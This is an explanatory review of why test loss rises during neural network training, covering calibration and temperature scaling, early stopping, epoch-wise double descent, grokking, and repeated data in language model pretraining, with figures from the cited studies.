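*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Chuan Guo and colleagues, introduced temperature scaling. They reported that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident, and that calibration could get worse even as classification error fell. Their training curves show the networks starting to overfit cross-entropy as training continues. Temperature scaling lowers the cross-entropy again by spreading the probabilities more evenly. They also proved that it gives the most evenly spread probabilities that satisfy one condition: averaged over the held-out examples, the correct class's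 logit must equal the probability-weighted mean of all the logits. In the two-class example, this means that confidence equals 90%.

### How fast the logits grow

When a training example has a large margin m, the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class, its loss is about exp(−m), and the slope of the loss with respect to m is about the same size. Each step of gradient descent increases the margin by an amount proportional to exp(−m), so the margin grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps, and adding 2.3 to it takes ten times as many steps.

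Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers. They assume that some choice of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that gradient descent uses a small fixed step without regularization. The weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

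where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

The training loss falls like 1/t. The loss on a new example that ŵ misclassifies grows like ln t, so a single such example in the validation set makes the validation loss grow without limit. The direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ very slowly, typically with an error of order 1/ln t, so some predicted classes can still change, often for the better, when the training loss is already tiny.

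Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. The weight norm below is the length of the last layer's weight vector.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
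| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The theorem does not cover this network. It extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is training and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. The norm's growth is still close to logarithmic, at 3.2 per unit of ln t between epochs 50 and 400 and 3.1 between epochs 400 and 4,000.

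Validation loss more than doubles over the run, while validation error falls by more than a quarter. Soudry and colleagues conclude that validation error is a better guide than validation loss to when to stop. The table supports this up to about epoch 400. After that, ten times as much training lowers the error by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance even with 10,000 validation images.

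They also found that Adam, an optimizer with adaptive step sizes, reaches zero training error without converging to the maximum-margin direction. Any benefit from approaching that direction may therefore not carry over to networks trained with Adam.

### When accuracy falls too

The maximum-margin solution fits every training label, including the wrong ones. With noisy labels, approaching it can make classification worse. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed this case under these assumptions:

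- The inputs are Gaussian with finite total variance.
- Each label is random, with a probability given by a logistic function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression can therefore represent the true probabilities exactly.
- The signal is moderate, so even the true weights misclassify a constant share of new examples.
- The inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so some weight vector always fits all the training labels.

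The logistic risk is the expected cross-entropy on new examples, and the excess risk is the logistic risk minus the risk of the true weights. Wu and colleagues proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the excess risk goes to zero as the number of examples grows, for every problem that meets the assumptions. If training continues forever, the risk goes to infinity, and the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities never falls below a positive constant.

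The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

We can infer little about accuracy from the result on risk, because the risk goes to infinity whenever the weights grow without limit in a fixed direction, even if that direction classifies well. Wu and colleagues therefore analyzed classification error separately. They considered a class of problems with n training examples, in which the signal lies in a few directions and the total number of input directions is a large constant times n ln n. In these problems, any linear classifier that fits all the training labels has, with high probability, an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Ignoring constants, this lower bound halves when n goes from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed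 grows only polynomially as the target excess error shrinks. If neither the length of the true weight vector nor the total variance grows with n, about 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the upper bound on excess error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, logistic risk and classification error both fell and then rose as the model came to fit all the labels.

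The two theories are compatible because Soudry and colleagues prove only which direction the weights converge to. Whether that direction classifies new examples well depends on the data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on settings in which the maximum-margin solution generalizes well despite noise. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, which may be why the convolutional network's validation error kept falling.

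Wu and colleagues also extended part of the previous section's comparison between early stopping and ridge regression to any smooth convex loss. The weights after t steps point within 45 degrees of the solution with a matching penalty on squared weights, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. This guarantee is looser than the one Ali and colleagues proved for linear regression, but it holds at every stopping time.

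### Which examples cause the rise

If growing logits cause the rise in test loss, the rise should come from the examples the network gets wrong, while the loss on most others keeps falling. In *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021) found this pattern in the losses of individual examples.

They first trained 95 two-layer networks without regularization on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The hidden layer had between 7 and 2,000 units. Each network trained until it classified all 5,000 images correctly, which took about 3,000 epochs for the smaller ones. In the narrow networks, validation loss rose after its minimum and validation accuracy fell. In the wider ones, validation loss and accuracy tended to rise together, even before the network had fitted every training example.

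Venter and colleagues then trained 80 more networks with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of data, some of them on Fashion-MNIST, a slightly harder dataset of clothing images. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss tended to rise much more while accuracy was still improving.

In four networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each, the loss on the vast majority of validation examples fell during training, while the loss on a small minority kept rising. The examples with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of the training, meaning that their loss exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. A large majority of the examples were never outliers.

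In the two-class example, too, the same 10% of cases produce the whole rise. As expected, some of the networks' weights also grew at about the same time as the outliers' losses. Venter and colleagues suggest that these weights grew to fit unusual training examples, which raised the loss on some validation examples. This explanation is more specific than a general growth of the logits, and the plots can't separate the two. Temperature scaling at each checkpoint would help separate them, because it removes the effect of general growth.

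In *Learning from few examples*, Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022) trained a 152-layer network, pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Validation cross-entropy rose for most of the training, while accuracy and AUC improved. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image from one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen image from the other; 0.5 is chance.) They conjectured that a few confident mistakes caused the rise, because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and tried to test this by changing the loss function.

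To check this, they trained one network with cross-entropy and another with a cosine loss, on a data set with 2,170 training images. The cosine loss is 1 + cos(πp), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is 0 for a confident correct answer and at most 2 for a confident mistake. The second network's validation loss fell throughout training, although the network still made confident mistakes.

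The result fits the explanation, but the cosine loss would hide even severe overconfidence. In the two-class example, its average is 1 + 0.8 cos(πp), where p is the probability of the predicted class. This falls from 0.24 at p = 0.9 to 0.20 at p = 1, so a network that is wrong 10% of the time scores best when it is always certain. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is a proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, is both proper and bounded, and it rises slightly over the same range, from 0.18 to 0.20. Bounding the loss can make the rise much smaller, but in this example the rise disappears only with a loss that rewards overconfidence.

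The experiment changed the training loss along with the validation loss, so the two networks were different. Scoring a single network with both losses would have been a cleaner test. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why the network makes confident mistakes.

### Calibration error and refinement error

For cross-entropy and other proper losses, statisticians can split the expected loss into a part that comes from wrong confidence and a part that remains when the confidence is right. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use this to study training curves. Let p be the probabilities that the network predicts for an example, and let C be the actual class frequencies among all examples that get the same prediction p. For cross-entropy,

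expected loss = E[Σₖ Cₖ log(Cₖ/pₖ)] + E[−Σₖ Cₖ log Cₖ]

The first term, the calibration error, is zero when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The second, the refinement error, is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the prediction is known. In the two-class example at c = 10, the loss of 1.000 consists of a refinement error of 0.325 and a calibration error of 0.675. The refinement error is the same at every c, so the rise in loss comes entirely from the calibration error.

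Refinement error measures more than accuracy does. Suppose a second network is also right 90% of the time, but its predictions fall into two equally large groups, one 98% accurate and the other 82% accurate. If it gives the two groups different probabilities, its refinement error is 0.285 instead of 0.325, because its output shows which answers are more doubtful.

Berta and colleagues proved that the refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any function of the network's output can achieve. The calibration error is therefore the loss that a correction after training could remove. Searching over all functions would badly overfit a finite validation set, so they estimate refinement error with the loss after temperature scaling. This estimate is too high if a single temperature can't fully correct the probabilities.

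Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and estimated two parts of the validation loss during training, calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error reached its minimum first and then rose while refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest between the two minima. They therefore propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error and correcting the calibration afterwards.

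As they explain in an appendix, the curve exaggerates the effect because they switched off weight decay, a standard penalty that limits the growth of the weights. They used it in their main experiments and observed that regularization and the learning-rate schedule both affect how calibration error changes during training.

Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Berta and colleagues calculated both for logistic regression while varying the strength of a penalty on squared weights. When most inputs were about equally informative, calibration error usually reached its minimum at a stronger penalty, which corresponds to stopping earlier. When only a few of many inputs were informative, refinement error did instead. They suggest that genomics may be an example of this. A rise in loss there could include a decline in the model's ability to tell the classes apart,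 which temperature scaling can't fix.

The decomposition helps to separate logit growth from the noise fitting described in the previous section, though not completely. Pure logit growth leaves the refinement error unchanged. Noise fitting can raise the refinement error by making the classes harder to tell apart, but it can also produce confident mistakes that count partly as calibration error. If the loss still rises after temperature scaling, uniform logit growth is not the only cause. If the scaled loss stays flat, the network may still have memorized some noise without visibly worsening its predictions.

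### When the rise does harm

A rise in loss that comes entirely from logit growth does harm only when an application uses the predicted probabilities, not just the predicted class. Suppose a clinic lets software decide a case if the predicted probability of error is below 1%, and sends all other cases to a doctor. In the two-class example at c = 10, the predicted probability of error is about 1 in 22,000 for every case, so the doctor sees none of them and one decision in ten is wrong. After temperature scaling, the predicted probability of error is 10%, and the doctor sees every case. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a predicted probability of 0.3 that a pedestrian is present should mean that there is one 30% of the time.

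The retinal networks show how misleading raw probabilities can be. On the data set Berk and colleagues used for the loss experiment, six networks reached a test AUC of only 0.61 or 0.62, not much better than chance. Yet by the end of training with cross-entropy, most of the predicted probabilities for the validation images were close to 0 or 1. The rise in validation loss was a useful warning of this overconfidence, even though accuracy was improving.

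Temperature scaling can reduce miscalibration with little compute, but a single temperature can't correct different errors in different classes. Zhao and colleagues studied this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. With 50 training images per class instead of 500, the network became more overconfident, mainly because it was less accurate. With 30% of the training labels corrupted, it became underconfident, because training stopped before it had fitted the wrong labels. When some classes had more label noise than others, the network tended to be underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones. Fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class improved calibration, though this left fewer validation examples for each temperature.

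Overconfidence is also less universal than it seemed in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the calibration of some newer image classifiers worsened only slowly as the data became less like their training data, so the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger problem. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over the data are often well calibrated, though fine-tuning over several epochs tends to make them overconfident.

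## When the rise in test loss reverses

A rise in test loss doesn't always last until the end of training. In the linear example where the signal lay in a slow direction, test error rose while the model fitted noise and fell again as it learned the signal. In deep networks, test error can also rise and fall again within one run, usually after an early fall. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues called this pattern epoch-wise double descent in *Deep Double Descent* (2019).

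### Label noise and network size

Nakkiran and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and a five-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained transformers to translate German into English and English into French. In many of the image experiments, they gave 5% to 20% of the training images a random wrong label. These labels stayed the same in every epoch, so a network could memorize them. The ResNets trained for up to 4,000 epochs.

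When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the shape of the test error curve depended on the width of the network. In networks too small to fit the training set, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit it by the end of training, test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose to a peak around the time training error approached zero, and then fell again.

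The peak was higher with more label noise, though Nakkiran and colleagues show its height only in plots. It appeared with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent, and under three kinds of learning-rate schedule. The researchers found it in every setting they tested with at least 10% wrong labels, but in none of the eight they tested without added label noise, which included CIFAR-100 and translation.

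In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked more closely at low noise levels by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds for each combination of width and noise. With no added noise, test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5% noise, or 1,250 wrong labels among 50,000 images, a small hump appeared in the test error of the wider networks, about as large as the curve's usual fluctuations. They found no hump below that noise level.

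When a network of standard width was trained with 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, test error was lowest at the end of training, so stopping at the first minimum gave a worse network. With 10% wrong labels, test error rose well above its first minimum, then fell again but not as low as that minimum. Stopping soon after the first minimum therefore does harm only in a narrow range of noise levels. The limits of this range are uncertain, because Nakkiran and colleagues report that with 10% noise the error at the end can be below the first minimum. The two studies used different optimizers and widths, which may explain the difference.

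### Adding several U-shaped curves

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) explains the hump by differences in learning speed. In linear regression, the total excess error is a sum of curves, one for each direction, and a curve is U-shaped if its direction carries signal. The total can rise when the model starts to fit noise in a fast direction. This rise levels off once the weight in that direction has nearly reached its final value. If the error in a slower direction is still falling then, the total starts to fall again.

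Their example has two directions, one with λ = 1 and β = 1.5 and the other with λ = 0.0225 and β = 10. Each contributes 2.25 to the starting error. Suppose σ²/n = 2, which is a lot of noise but makes the hump easy to see. The last column gives the total if only the fast direction is noisy.

| Time t | Fast direction | Slow direction | Total excess error | Total without noise in the slow direction |
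|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 3.9 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 33.5 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 3.63 | 2.02 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Training loss falls throughout, while total test loss falls to 3.23, climbs to 3.82 and then falls to 3.06, below its first minimum. With noise in both directions, test loss finally rises to 4 as the model overfits in the slow direction too.

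A larger step size for the slow direction removes the hump. If the step is 44 times as large, both directions reach their minimum at about t = 0.75, where the total is 2.12. With equal steps, the best stopping time gives 3.06. Heckel and Yilmaz derived the step sizes that line up the minima for any number of directions. Their formula requires the true weights and the noise level, which are unknown in practice, so they suggest tuning the step sizes by trial.

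They then tried this on deep networks, using CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Early in training, the five-layer network's predictions were most sensitive to the weights of its last layer, so that layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. Giving the last layer a smaller step size removed the hump and lowered the best test error reached during training. Reducing the step size for the later half of the layers in ResNet-18 also removed the hump.

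The theory applies to these networks only by analogy. For a very wide two-layer network, Heckel and Yilmaz proved an upper bound on test error built from U-shaped curves, but a hump in the bound doesn't prove a hump in the error. They did find a hump in the error when they simulated such a network. The simulation used targets without noise, so a reversal can occur without wrong labels.

### What a second layer adds

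Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards understanding epoch-wise double descent in two-layer linear neural networks*, asked what changes when a model has two layers of weights but no nonlinearity. The output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but the effective weight z in each direction is now the product of a weight from each layer. With suitable starting weights, the directions learn independently, and each follows

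dz/dt = √(γ² + 4η²z²) (s − λz)

Here s measures how strongly inputs in that direction covary with the outputs, η is the geometric mean of the two layers' learning rates, and γ is a constant fixed by the learning rates and starting weights. If one layer is frozen, η is zero and the equation reduces to linear regression, where λ sets the speed. If γ is zero, a weight that starts near zero grows very slowly at first, and s largely sets the speed. The network can then learn two directions with the same input variance at different speeds because one is more strongly related to the output.

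Olmin and Lindsten proved that the error curve of a single direction can fall, rise or be U-shaped, but cannot have two descents. A hump in the total error therefore requires at least two directions. They also showed that, for a hump to appear in linear regression, the rise in the fast direction must start levelling off before the slow direction reaches its minimum. If fitted noise makes up half of the final weight in both directions, and all weights start at zero, the fast direction must be learned at least twice as fast as the slow one.

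Two-layer networks can also meet the condition when the slow direction starts on a plateau and is still speeding up as the fast direction begins to overfit. In both models the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a very large difference in speed can hide the hump because one curve dominates the sum.

Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, offers a related explanation from the mathematics of systems with two time scales.

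### The capacity explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues had proposed a different cause. They define effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error close to zero. Longer training raises this complexity. They hypothesize that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but can raise or lower test error when the two are about equal.

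The intuition comes from linear models. A model that can only just fit the training data can do so in essentially one way, and forcing it to fit wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. With more capacity, a model can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little harm to other predictions. This is similar to the peak that Advani and colleagues found when the number of weights equaled the number of examples.

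The capacity account correctly predicts that test loss peaks near the point where the network fits its training set. In the experiments, changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule moved that point, and the peak moved with it. Differences in learning speed alone don't predict where the peak will be.

However, several results support the account based on speed. Heckel and Yilmaz's linear formula applies when there are far more examples than weights. Such a model can't fit noisy training data exactly, however long it trains. Under the capacity hypothesis, its test error should therefore fall steadily, but it can rise for a while before falling again. This is not a formal counterexample, because Nakkiran and colleagues stated the hypothesis for neural networks. Heckel and Yilmaz also measured how much the five-layer network's predictions varied between training sets. This variance kept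 rising during training, whereas in theories of double descent with model size it rises and then falls.

Stephenson and Lee tested the role of slow features by reducing the training images to their 100 largest principal components, which contain 90% of the variance and mostly describe large shapes. The hump disappeared, although the network could still fit the training images. Test error got worse, as one would expect if the deleted components were slow to learn but useful.

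In another experiment, Stephenson and Lee trained the network normally and at each checkpoint replaced the last layer with an approximation of the weights it would have reached after unlimited training. This also removed the hump, and with noisy labels it lowered test error. They regard the result as a counterexample to the capacity hypothesis, because the network still goes from not fitting the training set to fitting it. That seems too strong, since the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall near that point. But the result shows that capacity alone doesn't determine whether a hump appears, and the interventions on step sizes, features and the last layer all point to learning speed as a cause.

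### Grokking

The most extreme reversals occur in small arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The full table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was shown to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so it could infer the numbers' order and size only from the equations.

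Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and for most of that time the run looked like overfitting that would not reverse. The loss then began to fall again.

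The delay depends on the amount of data. In another task, which combines rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table. Within that range, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%, so reaching it with 25% of the table would take five to eight times as long as with 30%. With larger training sets, the training and held-out accuracy curves stayed closer together. The network never generalized on some operations within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

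Weight decay had the largest effect of the methods that Power and colleagues compared. It more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most of the others. But it isn't essential, since the million-step run generalized without it. Power and colleagues omitted it from that run to show how late generalization can begin.

In a different toy task, Google's PAIR research group found that the network kept overfitting when weight decay was too low. When it did generalize, test loss dropped abruptly, though most of the weights changed smoothly. Training loss rose slightly before the drop, as the weights became smaller at the expense of some fit. The group stresses that grokking disappears if the model size, data size or weight decay isn't just right.

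Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and epoch-wise double descent are the same process. They repeated the division experiment and found a small early peak in test accuracy, because the network quickly learned that zero divided by anything is zero, which covers about 1% of the table. As the network memorized the training equations, its accuracy on the other held-out equations fell below chance, then rose to nearly 100% much later. The double descent is hard to see in accuracy but clear in loss.

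"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" describes training as a competition between three patterns: a quickly learned rule of thumb that generalizes, memorization that doesn't, and a slowly learned pattern that generalizes and eventually dominates. If the rule of thumb works well and the slow pattern is only moderately better, the curve shows double descent. If the rule of thumb is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the curve shows grokking. One mechanism could therefore produce both curves, but the model's learning speeds and success rates are assumptions, so it can't establish that real networks work this way.

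### Delayed generalization in larger models

Researchers can produce grokking in more realistic tasks by changing the training setup. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on images, text and molecules, though the effect was sometimes weaker than in arithmetic. A common method is to start with unusually large weights, which lets the network fit the training data before it finds a solution that generalizes. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the original setting of grokking as relatively narrow and notes that in large-scale training the test curve usually stays close to the training curve.

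Several recent papers report grokking in language models, but they have to change its definition. Pretraining typically passes over the data about once, so the model doesn't keep training for a long time on data it has already memorized. For this reason, and because benchmark tasks differ greatly from the text prediction that models are trained on, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) replaces the usual comparison between training and test loss. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. It compares performance on material the model had already been exposed to with performance on other material, and finds delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena.

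*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports grokking in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for its solutions to families of programming problems.

These studies are good evidence that some abilities appear late in the training of large models. They are much weaker evidence that a rising test loss will reverse, because a model can learn a grammatical rule late even when its average loss on new text falls throughout training.

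### Collapse after grokking

Good test accuracy reached through grokking may not last either. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose late, as in other grokking experiments, and then fell while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this fall anti-grokking.

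*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a substantial late drop in modular addition as well as in the digit network. Weight decay made the drop smaller in the digit network. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) likewise found a more severe drop without weight decay. It also describes a warning sign in the weights, called correlation traps, which appeared only during the decline after grokking. If this pattern holds more widely, correlation traps could be used to detect a collapse without any test data.

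So far, the evidence comes mostly from small networks and extremely long training. Few experiments run long enough to look for a collapse. For example, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) ends its grokking runs after at most 50,000 steps, 1/200 as many as Prakash and Martin's, and leaves the question to later work.

### Predicting a reversal from the first minimum

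A curve that ends at its first minimum is little help in predicting what would happen later. In the two-direction example, the totals with and without noise in the slow direction agree to two decimal places at t = 0.8, but with unlimited training one ends at 4.00 and the other at 2.00. The difference comes from the slow direction, which the model has hardly begun to learn at the first minimum.

In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, test error peaked near the point where the network fitted its training set, so a run that stops well before then can't rule out a later fall. The share of wrong labels matters even more. For standard image classification and translation with clean labels, the default assumption should be that test error won't rise to a peak and then fall again. Grokking and the noise-free simulation by Heckel and Yilmaz show that reversals can happen with clean labels,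 but both involve small artificial tasks.

"Clean" here means without deliberately added errors. Stephenson and Lee report that CIFAR-100 has many more ambiguous or wrong labels than CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-100 showed no reversal until Nakkiran and colleagues added random labels. The 2.5% threshold may therefore not apply to people's labelling mistakes, which tend to be less random.

Networks trained on clean labels may also change in ways that don't show up in test error. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) measured how much convolutional networks rely on shape versus texture. With noisy labels, this balance shifted back and forth along with the test error. It also reversed without label noise, where test error was not expected to show double descent.

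Reversals of test loss may be rarer still in image classifiers. The image experiments above measured classification error, and growing logits can keep raising the loss while the error falls, as in the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues. In grokking, the loss eventually falls because the network ends up classifying nearly all held-out examples correctly, and greater confidence in correct answers lowers the loss.

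## Repeated data in language model training

The image classifiers in the previous sections trained on the same pictures for dozens or thousands of epochs. Most large language models have passed over their training text about once, so their training and test losses fall almost together. Repetition has become more common because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of good text, and as a result the two losses have again begun to diverge late in training.

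### One pass over fresh text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average cross-entropy per token. Training software usually computes the loss on a batch just before using that batch to update the weights. In a single pass over the data, the model has not yet trained on that batch, so the batch works like a small held-out set. If the test text comes from the same source, the training and test curves both estimate the expected loss of the current weights on new text. They can differ only by chance or because the software averages the training loss over recent batches.

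A one-pass learning curve therefore can't show how much the model has memorized. At the end of training, the model would probably have a lower loss on the early batches than on new text, but the usual training curve doesn't include that measurement.

Test loss is also less likely to rise during the first epoch, because each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the expected loss on new text, which is what the test measures. From the second epoch on, training lowers the loss on one particular collection of text, including its accidental patterns, and the training loss reflects memory of that text as well as general skill. For a few epochs, the model still has much to learn from the text and test loss keeps falling. Later, the harm from fitting accidental patterns can outweigh the gain, and test loss then rises.

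Even a single pass through the training data repeats some passages, because some web pages contain the same text. A small amount of duplicated data can matter if it is repeated many times. In a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a language model significantly worse.

### The 2023 scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's final loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one, named after the language model Chinchilla, assumes that no training text is repeated. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) extended it to repeated text. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters (weights), some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

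Their formula replaces the number of tokens with a smaller "effective" number D′. With U unique tokens and k epochs,

D′ = U + 15.4 U (1 − exp(−(k − 1)/15.4))

loss = 521/N′^0.35 + 1488/D′^0.35 + 1.87

The 1.87 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an infinitely large model. N′ is the number of parameters, discounted in a similar way if the model is too large for its data. Four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs as 10.6, and 64 epochs as 16.1. The total never exceeds 16.4, however long training continues.

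Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Repetition still brought useful gains up to about 16 epochs, after which the gains shrank quickly.

Because D′ always grows with k, the formula can predict that loss will level off but not that it will rise. Measured loss did rise in some runs, including models trained for 44 epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting the formula. They expected better regularization to prevent the rise. Some of their models, trained on 100 million tokens, also showed a reversal like those in the previous section; their loss rose at about 200 epochs and fell again with more epochs.

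### Laws that allow loss to rise

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the full benefit of each repeated token and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law for a model with N parameters is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(kU)^β + P(k − 1)N/U

E is the loss that always remains, and the other letters without a definition are fitted constants. The third term falls with every epoch, but by less each time, while the penalty grows steadily. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the number of epochs with the lowest loss:

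k* = (βB U^(1−β) / (PN))^(1/(1+β))

A larger model reaches its minimum test loss after fewer epochs, while more unique text delays the minimum. If β is about 0.35, as in the 2023 formula, doubling the model's size cuts k*, the number of epochs to the minimum, by about 40%.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice that follows from their law. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the 2023 law recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs. A more flexible version of the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both models, and the second was better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.)

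*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the minimum directly. The study trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, with a separate run for each number of epochs, so every run ended with its learning rate fully lowered. The lowest loss came after 15.3 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 epochs for one with 2 billion. Over this range, doubling the model size cut the best number of epochs by about 30%, somewhat less than the simple formula gives. The three smallest models, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs.

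When unique text grew in proportion to model size, the minimum test loss stayed near four epochs for web text. There is therefore no single limit on the number of epochs, and larger models seem less tolerant of repetition often because they have less text per parameter.

The answer also depends on what the repeated run is compared with. The four-epoch limit of 2023 is based on comparing repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. Someone who has no more text has to compare a longer run with a shorter run on the same text. The longer run can still have the lower test loss well after the point where fresh text would have been clearly better, but not once test loss has passed its minimum. In another set of runs by Chai and Xiong, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching single-epoch run ended with a higher loss than that run, a result that the 2023 type of formula cannot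 produce.

Some kinds of text can be repeated more times than others before test loss rises. Small models, each trained on one of seven sources, all improved for at least four epochs. After 16 epochs, the test loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Code is more predictable than prose, and loss generally rose faster on the more predictable sources.

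The order of repetition also matters. Chai and Xiong normally went through the whole collection before starting again. When they instead repeated each block of text several times in a row, held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher, but the generalization gap, the difference between held-out and training loss, nearly disappeared. Choosing the order with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the much worse model.

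### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

None of Chai and Xiong's runs used dropout or weight decay, so their test loss may reach its minimum earlier than it would with regularization. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. If nothing else in the simple formula changed, this would multiply the best number of epochs by about 2.4.

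Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains from regularization. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the validation loss. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher validation loss than one with 600 million.

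They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest sizes. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the larger ones. With these settings, validation loss fell steadily as the models grew.

Kim and colleagues also built ensembles by training several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, then averaging their logits. The excess loss shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models, as independent errors do when averaged. The table gives their estimates of the lowest achievable loss. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

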